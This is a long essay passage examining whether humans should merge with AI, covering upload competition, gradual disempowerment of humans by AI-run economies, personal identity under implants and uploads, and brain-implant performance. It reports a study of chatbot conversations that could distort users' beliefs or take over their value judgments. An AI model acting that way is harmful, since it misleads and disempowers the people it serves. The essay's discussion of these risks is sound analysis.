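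Buterin described the mechanism to 80,000 Hours as a return of the Malthusian trap, in which population grows until it uses up any surplus. This can happen even if almost nobody wants to reproduce. If 99 out of 100 uploads never copy themselves, but the remaining one and all its copies double in number every year, there will be 128 of them after seven years, outnumbering the other 99. As the population grows, pay falls towards the cost of the computing that keeps a mind running. While one mind spends time on leisure, its rivals earn money to make more copies of themselves. Buterin compared the outcome to the conditions of factory workers in the early 19th century.

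Buterin fears that this competition could leave only the less conscious minds able to pay for their own computing. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to get into a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light, to stay ahead on the frontier. Even if that saved him, everyone else would still face the competition.

Competition may not select against consciousness. If consciousness comes as part of the ability to plan and learn, productive minds will keep it. If it is a separate feature that uses a lot of resources, minds that lose it will run more efficiently. No one knows which is true. Bostrom has called the bad outcome a "Disneyland with no children", meaning a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness.

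The threat to moral effort is easier to see, because it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. A mind that stops to ask whether its work is doing any good uses computing time that a less scrupulous copy spends working. Scrupulous people face a milder form of this problem today, because they don't have to compete with a thousand copies of an unscrupulous person. Unlike a change in one person's values after an implant, this process doesn't require any individual to change. Every upload could keep exactly the values it started with, and the population would still come to consist of those whose values made them the best workers.

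Uploading therefore solves the problem of the slow brain but doesn't end the competition. It might still be better than replacement by autonomous AI, since the survivors would at least have begun as people. But what Buterin wanted to protect would still depend on limiting the competition, which uploading doesn't do.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the future without implants or uploads, and without any AI trying to seize power. This is the main argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who call the process gradual disempowerment. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, and they think this is partly because these systems need people. Voters and customers steer them deliberately, but people are also protected because nothing works without human labour and thought. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for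 over a century. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, whereas a state funded by oil has less reason to do so. Buterin's despot, who has to work through subordinates, depends on people in the same way.

If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and patrols the streets, that protection disappears. Elections could carry on as before, and people might even get richer through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, while having less and less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also mention a scenario from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals close faster, forming a "production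 web" with no commercial reason to look after people. In such an economy, the freight broker could no longer count on customers who wanted to deal with a person, because the customers would be machines too.

People also can't easily use one system to repair another. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on the state while it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

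Merging is aimed at the right problem, which is how to keep people needed. But it protects them only if the human part of a merged worker does something that others can't get more cheaply elsewhere. A broker who approves everything her AI proposes has no more bargaining power than one who has been dismissed. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question, and a merged worker could go from being helped to being displaced without noticing.

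*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment but warns that dependence doesn't have to end that way. Most city dwellers, for example, depend completely on a water company without being ruled by it. For the loss to be permanent, people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they don't show that merging would offer any special protection, since strikes, elections and lawsuits could interrupt the process whether or not anyone had an implant.

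Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with researchers at Anthropic on the study of Claude conversations, which looks at individuals instead of whole societies. Sharma and colleagues say that a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars isn't disempowered by that.

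Software rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user, because the researchers usually couldn't observe what people went on to do. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who was leaving feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This last result is the most worrying for merging, because it suggests that people won't reliably object when an AI starts making judgments for them. But the study covers typed conversations with a chatbot,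 and a merged mind might behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues also expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing directly with autonomous AI. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone, but their output doesn't reflect the values of the humans in them, important work will drift away from human values while humans are still doing some of it. On this view, a merged workforce could be a stage on the way to replacement. This is only a forecast, but it fits the broker's story well.

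### Could a law keep the human in?

Wiblin told Buterin that the question is whether anyone can ban pure AI and insist on the hybrid at all times, which he thought would be "a heavy lift". If governments can enforce a ban on autonomous AI, the ban itself keeps humans in charge, and people may not need to merge at all. If they can't, merged humans will lose to machines with no human part.

Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, argues that AI should be a bicycle for the mind. Bicycle racing illustrates the dilemma. People still race bicycles, although motorcycles are much faster, because the organisers forbid motors and inspect the frames for hidden ones. If the organisers stopped doing this, cyclists would lose to riders with motors. Since the rule is what protects the cyclists, a similar rule would protect people who preferred to run.

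A ban on autonomous AI would be much harder to enforce than a ban on motors. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. Countries that kept such a rule might also fall behind countries that didn't, so that people would have the least power in the strongest economies. A firm could also get around the ban by employing someone to agree with everything the AI proposes. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reports that people who let AI plan and do everything for them are already nicknamed "meat proxies". For the ban to be worth having, regulators would need to check that the human was really deciding something, which is far harder than checking that a human is present.

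The best reply in defense of merging is that a ban on autonomous AI is easier to keep when people give up less by keeping it. The dilemma leaves this out by assuming that the ban either works or doesn't, regardless of what else people can do. In the example above, a country that outlaws autonomous AI gives up a thousandfold gain in speed if its people are unaided, but an elevenfold gain if they have merged with AI and need to handle only 1% of the work. An elevenfold gain is still a large temptation, but fewer people would risk prison for it, and governments could probably enforce the law with less surveillance, which is an important goal of d/acc. The implant industry Buterin hopes for would also lobby for the ban, because the ban would outlaw its competition.

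This reply seems right, but it shows only that merging could matter in the middle cases, where a ban would collapse if humans had just hand-held tools but would hold if they had something nearly as good as autonomous AI. Nobody knows how wide that range is, and it would probably narrow with time. If machines became 10,000 times as fast as people, the same merged humans would give up a hundredfold gain by keeping the ban, instead of an elevenfold one.

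They could close the gap again by letting less of the work pass through the human. With the original machine and 0.1% of the work passing through her, autonomous AI is only about twice as fast as the merged pair, so keeping a ban would mean giving up fairly little. But she then does one hour of work in every thousand, and whether the ban still protects her agency depends on what she does with that hour. It might be plenty for a shipowner who only wants to choose the destination, but far too little if she also has to make sure the ship is going there.

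## What has to continue: the person, the species or the values

A person who chooses only the goals may still have as much control as she wants. But after years of merging with AI, it isn't obvious that she is still the human Buterin wanted to keep in charge. He concludes that the superintelligence running the world had better be a human one, and he assumes that merging produces something human.

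"Still human" could mean that the same person is alive, that she lives a recognisably human life, or that she cares about the things humans cared about. A future can preserve one of these without the others. A perfect copy of a dead woman might share all her values without being her. A man with advanced dementia is plainly human, and most people would call him the same person, but he may have stopped caring about nearly everything he once valued.

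### Would the same person survive?

In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, the philosopher Susan Schneider asks people to imagine shopping for a better mind in 2040. A shop called the Center for Mind Design sells "Human Calculator", which gives customers a savant's ability at maths, and "Zen Garden", which gives them the mental states of a Zen master. It may soon sell "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider thinks customers should work out what they are before buying Merge, even if it is medically safe, because it could end their lives.

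An excerpt from Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You* in Nautilus gives the reasoning. Philosophers use "essential properties" for the characteristics that a thing must have for as long as it exists. If Merge removes one of the customer's essential properties, she is gone, however much the result resembles her. Philosophers disagree about what those properties are:

- On the psychological continuity theory, a person is her memories, her ability to reflect on herself and, more broadly, her overall psychological make-up. She could in principle move to silicon if that make-up survived the move.
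- On brain-based materialism, a person is the material she consists of, meaning her brain and body. Her thinking can't transfer to a different material, so an enhancement that replaces the material ends her.
- On the no-self view, there was never a person there, only a bundle of impressions, and "I" is a grammatical fiction. Nobody can fail to survive Merge. Someone who believes this might still buy it, perhaps to add more intelligence to the universe.

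Many supporters of uploading hold a version of the psychological continuity view that Schneider calls patternism. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is a pattern of computation, a computer that runs the pattern is running that person.

Schneider tests patternism against Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, and then a doctor tells him he can come out. The android has his memories and legal identity, but the man in the scanner still has the tumour. Patternism implies that both are Jake because they share a pattern, but only one of them can be, so having the right pattern can't be enough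 to make someone Jake.

A patternist could add that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Jake walked into the laboratory, walked out and flew to a colony on the Moon, whereas the android appeared somewhere else. This requirement gives a sensible answer about Jake, but it rules out surviving any upload, so the company's customers would be buying replacements for themselves.

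Another repair is to require uniqueness. On the standard definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if she is *uniquely* psychologically continuous with her. This prevents two people from both being Jake. If the scanner had destroyed the original, the android would have been Jake. But because the original survived, neither is uniquely continuous with the man who lay down, so the definition oddly implies that Jake stopped existing when someone built an android in another room.

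These puzzles are about copying, so they are weaker objections to adding a device to a brain that stays where it is. Schneider's worry about consciousness applies to both copies and implants. If microchips can't support consciousness, then someone who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with them would become what philosophers call a zombie, behaving as before but experiencing nothing. Schneider suspects that people will eventually find out whether chips can support consciousness, and she proposes two tests. Until then she would stick to slow, biological enhancements, though implants come first on Buterin's path.

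Schneider makes one exception. She told Horgan that if she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might try some brain chips and hope to get lucky. Buterin's argument puts humanity in a similar position, because he thinks every alternative to merging is either terrible or unstable. Someone who agrees with him could accept everything Schneider says about the risk and still choose to merge.

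### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* that people worry too much about whether they will be the same person. He imagines travelling to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter, down to that morning's shaving cut. After several years of these trips, he uses a new scanner that leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. His replica appears on a screen and promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book.

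Most people feel that the man on Earth is about to suffer something almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

His main reason comes from a different case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using triplets. Two sisters have suffered irreversible brain damage. A surgeon divides the third sister's brain, whose halves are functional duplicates, and puts one half in each of the others. Both patients wake up with her memories and plans. She can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say she is one rather than the other. So she is neither, and strictly speaking she has not survived. But it would be odd for her to regard this as death. If both patients faced a painful dental operation afterwards, she would have reason to dread it as if it were her own. She therefore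 has reason to care about the psychological connection with a future person rather than about identity, which usually comes with it.

Parfit also argues that some questions about how many people there are have no deep answer. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain, and tests afterwards suggest two streams of consciousness, each unaware of what the other sees. Parfit imagines being able to divide his mind at will by raising an eyebrow. He does this in the last fifteen minutes of a physics exam, works on a different calculation with each hand, then reunites his mind and copies out the better answer. Parfit thinks "one divided mind" and "two minds" are two descriptions of the same thing. If he is right, it may also be pointless to ask whether a woman and her AI are one mind or two once we know which thoughts reach which part and what each part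 controls.

The Teletransporter delivers someone with exactly the same psychology, while merging is meant to change it, so the Teletransporter case doesn't by itself show that supporters of merging have nothing to fear. It helps to separate connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an event or carrying out an intention, from continuity, which is an overlapping chain of those links. In an 18th-century example from Thomas Reid, an old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered stealing fruit as a boy, but the general doesn't. The general is continuous with the boy but, at least as far as memory goes, no longer connected to him.

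Parfit thought that both relations matter and left open how much weight each should have. If connectedness matters a great deal, a customer who comes out of Merge with new interests and a few faint memories of her old life has lost much of what makes survival worth wanting. On this view, the loss is a matter of degree, so she doesn't need to identify a moment when she died.

There are several objections to Parfit. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that stories like the teletransporter show much, since nobody developed the concept of a person with such machines in mind. Parfit answered that the stories reveal beliefs people already hold about themselves, some of which are false. Heidi Savage, in *What Matters in Survival* (2023), argues that standard continuity theories leave out part of what matters in survival, namely being a person at all, and she puts self-determination at the centre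 of her alternative. Others point out that people value there being only one of them. If two people continued someone's life equally well, they would have to share her house and her marriage. This objection matters more for uploads than for implants, because software is easy to copy.

### Replacing a brain a little at a time

A popular way to avoid the problem of copying is to replace the brain gradually. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. She notices nothing, and it would be absurd to say that she had died. The surgeon then replaces another neuron each day until her whole brain is artificial. If no single replacement kills her, she is still alive at the end. She avoids Jake's problem because there is never a second version of her and she follows an unbroken path through space and time. Kurzweil adds that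 living neurons already replace all their molecules within about a month.

The main objection is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful total. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but someone who keeps going ends up without one. Schneider uses "brain drain" for the possibility that a person who replaces too much of her brain with microchips will at some point kill herself. Neither Schneider nor the patient could say where that point is. If the chips send the signals that the neurons would have sent, the patient will say that she feels fine whether or not anyone is still there to feel it. Parfit's traveller calms himself before his first trip by remembering that his wife has often been teletransported and that there is nothing wrong with her, but a materialist would reply that her replica would also say she was fine.

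Even if the argument works, it shows only that a person can survive a change of material, because each chip does exactly what the old neuron did. Merging with AI to become superintelligent would also require a change in how she thinks. The philosopher Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, denies that making this change gradually makes it acceptable. Sudden dementia is more frightening than slow dementia, but anyone who has reason to avoid one has reason to avoid the other.

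Growing up is a friendlier comparison. An adult thinks in ways that an eight-year-old can't, but few people believe the child dies in becoming an adult. Agar answers that most children want to become adults. Parents are right to stop them marrying or joining the army at eight, since their adult selves will be better informed and would probably object. He doesn't think an adult has to defer in the same way to a future superintelligent self, who might consider her love for her husband worthless. This seems right for someone who doesn't want to be enhanced, but someone who does can still say that she is like the child who wants to grow up.

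The speed of a merger may still matter if psychology is what counts. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu consider couples who link their brains so closely that they become one mind. If this happens fast, each partner could lose their direct psychological links to the past even though the step-by-step chain continues, which they describe as "a kind of death". A slower change may preserve those links. They don't discuss AI, but their reasoning seems to apply to a person merging with a machine. It would favour a merger that takes decades rather than Schneider's five years, although Reid's example of the general shows that a slow change can also leave very little connection between the beginning and the end.

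### A human way of living

The same person might survive but no longer live as a human. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective), Erik Hoel argues that keeping humanity human is the most neglected of the obvious long-term goals, and one the average person would care about.

Émile Torres makes this case against merging in particular. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants and would have to work out "what a successful merge looks like". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. Torres (2026) replies in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* that merging is a way of replacing people. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and never age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them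 would dissolve and they would become a hive mind. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans".

*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) compares this with the hope that machines will inherit the world. AI successionists want to build autonomous AIs that would displace humans, like an invasive species released on an island. Other people in Silicon Valley reject that and want to be transformed into posthumans themselves. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want the resources they consume. If Torres is right, merging would reproduce the successor problem that Buterin hopes it will solve.

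This is a serious warning, but Torres treats several possibilities as certainties. Software minds that could share memories could also keep them private. Whether posthumans would tolerate people who were of no use to them depends on what posthumans care about, and people today spend a great deal on relatives who will never repay them. The evidence that merging has already begun is also thin. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew anyone in it who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands, but students who use chatbots this way can still learn to write.

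Nicholas Agar's more precise objection is to radical enhancement, which takes people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to that range. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years and having an intellect a thousand times faster than anyone's today, according to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The superintelligence that Buterin wants humans to reach would clearly be radical enhancement.

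Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End*, relied on what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. The philosopher John Danaher set out the reasoning in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). People should do what honours or promotes their values. Radical enhancement may create beings outside the human species, whose way of living may have no value from a human point of view. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

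Danaher noticed that Agar's argument moves from "may" to "should not". Agar bridges the gap with the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that people should avoid a policy that might have a terrible result, even if the chance is low. But the principle can't settle what to do until someone specifies which harms count, how much evidence is needed and what the remedy is. Buterin could apply the same principle with extinction as the harm and merging as the remedy. Danaher also asked why the line between species should matter so much morally, and why people couldn't simply adopt a point of view from which posthuman life is valuable.

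In his letter to Danaher, Agar relies less on that line. He says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman or being a chimpanzee, but that his own values would make it a mistake for him to become either. He argues that people love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and that a mind far beyond ours might get nothing from them. He also gives the example of someone with the Deep Blue chess computer on a chip in her brain, who could evaluate 200 million positions a second but would never have had Garry Kasparov's experience of slowly becoming good. *Technology will destroy human nature* raises the related worry that technology can damage something people hold dear by removing a constraint it depends on.

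The usual reply is that humans have always changed themselves with tools. The Notre Dame reviewer observes that, from the point of view of someone in the late 18th century, computers have already increased human intellectual powers enormously, and doubts that a laptop would have cheapened Descartes' mathematics. If our descendants find today's problems boring, they can look for harder ones. Torres partly agrees, since even the first humans used stone tools and many people now have pacemakers or cochlear implants. But Torres distinguishes technology that improves human life from technology that replaces it with something else.

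The reply works well against anyone who objects to implants as such, but less well against Agar, because tools have mostly changed what people can do and left their brains much as they were. People with laptops still fall in love, get jealous and enjoy *Emma*. Biology doesn't provide a clear line either. A woman with an implant has the same genes as before, and her children would be ordinary babies, whereas an upload has no genes. "Species" in this debate seems to be shorthand for a way of living that depends on human limits, and people can reasonably disagree about which limits they would miss.

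Agar, too, makes an exception if having posthuman children is the only way to avoid the apocalypse. In that case, he says, "go for it". So his disagreement with Buterin is partly about whether merging is the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

### A successor with the right values

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander writes that he could side with either man, depending on the future. He could side with Page if AIs and cyborgs settled the galaxy, argued about politics, built monuments to great robots and remembered humans fondly, but with Musk if a machine with no inner life killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips.

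His criteria for accepting the successors don't require a human body or a human ancestor. He would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals more than parts of a hive mind, and to have art, philosophy and curiosity that go beyond serving a narrow goal. He would also be much more willing to accept them if they didn't take over by force. If an alien fleet were coming to kill everyone on Earth, he would want humans to fight back even if the aliens were wiser and more cultured, and he adds that aliens who would do this aren't as superior as they think.

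Supporters of this view talk about a "worthy successor". Merging isn't necessary to create one, because a machine with no human part could meet every condition. It isn't sufficient either. Agar uses the example of the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds while they sleep. The victims keep all their memories, but they can no longer feel love or ambition, and they cheerfully set about converting everyone else. A merger could likewise keep every memory but leave nothing the original person would have thought worth having. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that Roman pagans and southern segregationists also felt that a strange new creed was taking over their neighbours' minds, so a change can be alarming without being a loss.

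Alexander thinks people won't merge with AI by default. He points out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. A brain-computer interface that can add 7 and 5 isn't much better than a calculator in the hand. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still the person's brain. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the humans add nothing. He expects any period when merged humans would have a similar advantage over AI alone to end before anyone knows how to merge.

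The point about rewiring creates a problem for Buterin separate from competition. To make the user superintelligent, an implant may have to change her so deeply that nobody could say whether she had survived. Some implant might make her superintelligent while leaving her plainly herself, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

Judging the future by its values has difficulties too, starting with whose values count. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* notes that some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, think highly of futures that contain "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Such a future would be close to perfect if only pleasure mattered, but it would fail Alexander's test because it would have no individuals and no curiosity. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Torres quotes, defines AI successionists as people who would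 hand the world to machines even if humans went extinct, and who think it wrong to align those machines with human values. Alexander wouldn't go nearly that far, and he doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear without a lot of deliberate work.

People also aren't interchangeable. Parents wouldn't swap their daughter for a kinder and cleverer girl, even if they knew the other girl would do more good. Alexander's condition about force partly answers this, because it protects people who don't want to be replaced. But in his happier story, humans may still die out peacefully, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. If that is a loss even though everyone consented and the robots are splendid, something besides values must matter.

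### Memory, planning and preferences

Suppose a retired teacher moves her mind into a machine over fifteen years. The machine takes over her memory first. When she tries to recall her wedding, it supplies the scene, and the brain tissue that stored the memory stops working. Five years later, it takes over planning. She decides to visit her sister in Lisbon, and the budget, the dates and a tactful way to ask to stay come to her as intentions already formed. Finally, the machine takes over her preferences and determines whether she wants to see her sister at all.

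| View | Memory moves | Planning moves | Preferences move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | She loses part of herself | She loses more, and may already be gone | She is probably gone |
| Psychological continuity | No loss if she remembers as before | No loss if the plans follow from her own aims | She loses as much as her preferences change |
| No-self view | There is no self to lose | There is no self to lose | There is no self to lose |
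| Human way of living | Little loss, unless her memory becomes superhuman | The loss begins | She no longer lives as a human |
| Right values | No loss | No loss | It depends on what she now wants |

On brain-based materialism, whether she survives depends largely on what happens to her brain tissue. If the machine only backed up her memories and her brain kept working, she would be no worse off than someone who keeps a diary. On the biological view, a person is a living human organism, with or without a mind, so she survives all three steps as long as her body stays alive. Defenders of this view still tend to agree that psychology matters more to how she should feel about the result.

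For Parfit, planning matters because intentions are among the connections between a person and her future. Parfit (1982) points out that someone who lost all such connections could not do anything, even think. But he could accept the teacher's second step, because her connections still exist and only run through different hardware. Torres, who has objected to students handing their critical thinking to chatbots, would probably object to this step too. Savage's emphasis on self-determination could also be a reason to reject it, if the teacher no longer directs her life when she chooses Lisbon and something else does the rest.

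The last step divides people most. If the machine forms exactly the preferences her brain would have formed, someone who cares about psychology or values has no grounds to object, while a materialist thinks she is dead and the machine is imitating her. If it forms different preferences, she might be delighted with them. But if the machine isn't conscious, nobody is there to be delighted, however good its preferences look, and the outcome would fail both Alexander's test and Schneider's.

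She could try to protect herself in advance, as one of Parfit's characters does. A young Russian nobleman intends to give the peasants the vast estates he will one day inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise to hold him to it. Years later he loses them. His wife still owes the promise to the older man if continuity is what matters, but she may not if what matters is connectedness. The teacher could likewise sign an instruction to disconnect the machine if she stops caring about her sister. Zohny and Savulescu discuss such instructions for linked couples and conclude that they are badly suited to these cases, because the merged person may no longer want anyone to carry them out.

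### Which goods need the same person?

Survival seems to require personal identity. Someone who merges because she fears death wants to be there afterwards herself, and a worthy successor is little comfort. But Buterin's fear of extinction is also a fear for humanity, which has always outlived its members. If Schneider's worst case is true and everyone merges, every individual could die while the population appeared to flourish. No one would report a disaster, because the replacements would all remember deciding to merge and believe it had worked. If Parfit is right, though, this might hardly be a loss.

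Agency requires less than personal identity. People make decisions about the future by forming plans that someone later carries out, and that later person must know about the plan and still care about it. If a merger broke those links every few months, people could still act, but they couldn't finish any plan that took longer. Most of the decisions Buterin cares about take much longer than that to carry out.

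Dispersed power requires many separate minds that can refuse to cooperate with one another. As long as such minds remained, it could outlast everyone now alive, as constitutions sometimes outlast the people who adopted them. A hive mind like the one Torres describes would destroy it, even if every person inside had survived.

Moral effort may not need personal identity either. Parfit's replica can finish the book, and a stranger with the same concerns could take up a dead woman's campaign for prison reform. Buterin values humans because they try to care about the good, and a successor could go on trying. But some parts of moral life are harder to pass on. Many philosophers think that people can be directly responsible only for what they did themselves, and it is hard to apologise for what someone else did or to keep someone else's promise. If merging replaced everyone with new people, they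 could still be kind to each other and, as heirs, try to put right what humans had done, but on this view they would not be directly responsible for it.

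## Can the human part of a merged system still decide?

Even if a woman who merges with an AI remains herself and still wants what she wanted before, she keeps her agency only if she can understand what the AI proposes, judge it, and answer in time to affect what happens. Researchers have measured how fast people can choose and how often their choices improve on a machine's, and the results are not encouraging for merging.

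### What implants do in late 2026

On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had been using a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. A robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Vance writes in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, that other people reach AI through chat windows while Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". In practice, the implant let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

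Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then allowed the company to begin LINK, the first American pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. Companies rely on pivotal trials when they seek permission to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant.

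In the trial described in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if using an ordinary keyboard, and software turned their brain signals into letters. One reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute. About 1.6% of the words were wrong, which Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) compares to the accuracy of able-bodied typists.

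Speech implants are faster. Neuralink announced in October 2026 that a participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one word in 17 wrong. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), notes that this is one person's result and that the company hasn't said what the test involved. Paradromics, a rival company, announced in September that its first participant had used her implant to choose her own words in a phone call with her grandchildren. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that another patient with ALS, at UC Davis, has used a speech implant independently for two years with 99% accuracy and works full time.

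These results are wonderful for people who had lost the ability to speak or move. They are much weaker evidence that implants would enhance healthy people, who can already communicate faster by talking or typing. An advanced typist manages about 120 words a minute, and a comfortable speed for a lecture is about 160. A healthy user of Neuralink's speech implant would communicate at less than half the speed of talking.

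The exception is cursor control. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that one Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North. That improvement would hardly persuade a healthy person to have brain surgery. All the participants in these trials had serious paralysis or speech loss, so there is no direct evidence of what such implants would do for anyone else.

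### What has gone into the brain

Most devices that write to the brain are at an earlier stage. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, lists several useful exceptions: stimulation that gives the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and improves her control of it, implants that detect an approaching epileptic seizure and respond with a pulse, and adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page describes a trial to restore sight as upcoming. The company has so far put its visual implant in a blind cat called Kaya.

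None of this comes close to putting a career plan in someone's mind as a hunch. Philip Sabes, a founding scientist at Neuralink who now runs Arbor Neuroscience, told a symposium in September 2026 that clinicians can't reliably predict what will happen after they stimulate a brain. He called current practice "poke and hope", according to Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium* (2026). If clinicians can't predict whether a pulse will relieve a patient's symptoms, they can't use pulses to convey something as complex as the terms of a contract.

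Better electrodes may not be enough to write skills into a brain either. Jiang considers copying piano playing from one person to another. The expert's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and hearing, and reflects years of correcting her own mistakes. A beginner with different hands would still have to practise, though stimulation might speed up the learning. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly. That question matters more for merging, because an AI adviser would mostly send ideas.

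### A narrow channel or a slow thinker

Musk, in his argument for implants, and Pugnet, in *Phase Lock*, both assume that human decisions are delayed by slow communication with machines, rather than by the time people need to make up their minds. If a judge on a remote island takes weeks to send her rulings, a telephone line would help only if the delay comes from the mail boat rather than from her deliberation.

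Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human judge is slow. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the person is doing. To get this figure, they ask how many different things someone could do in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

An advanced typist produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, since a reader who has seen the start of a word can usually guess the next letter. This gives:

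2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, which are much harder to predict than ordinary text. This suggests that their fingers aren't the main limit on their speed.

Blindfolded speedcubing gives better evidence because it separates taking in information from acting on it. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second, then solved it in about seven seconds. If acting were much slower than taking in information, solving would have taken nearly all of the time.

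Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory experiments and competitions. The table adds Neuralink's cursor record for comparison.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant | 11.3 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
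| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 |

The senses carry information far faster. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain therefore keeps only about one part in a hundred million of what it receives for use in behaviour, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that nobody can explain why.

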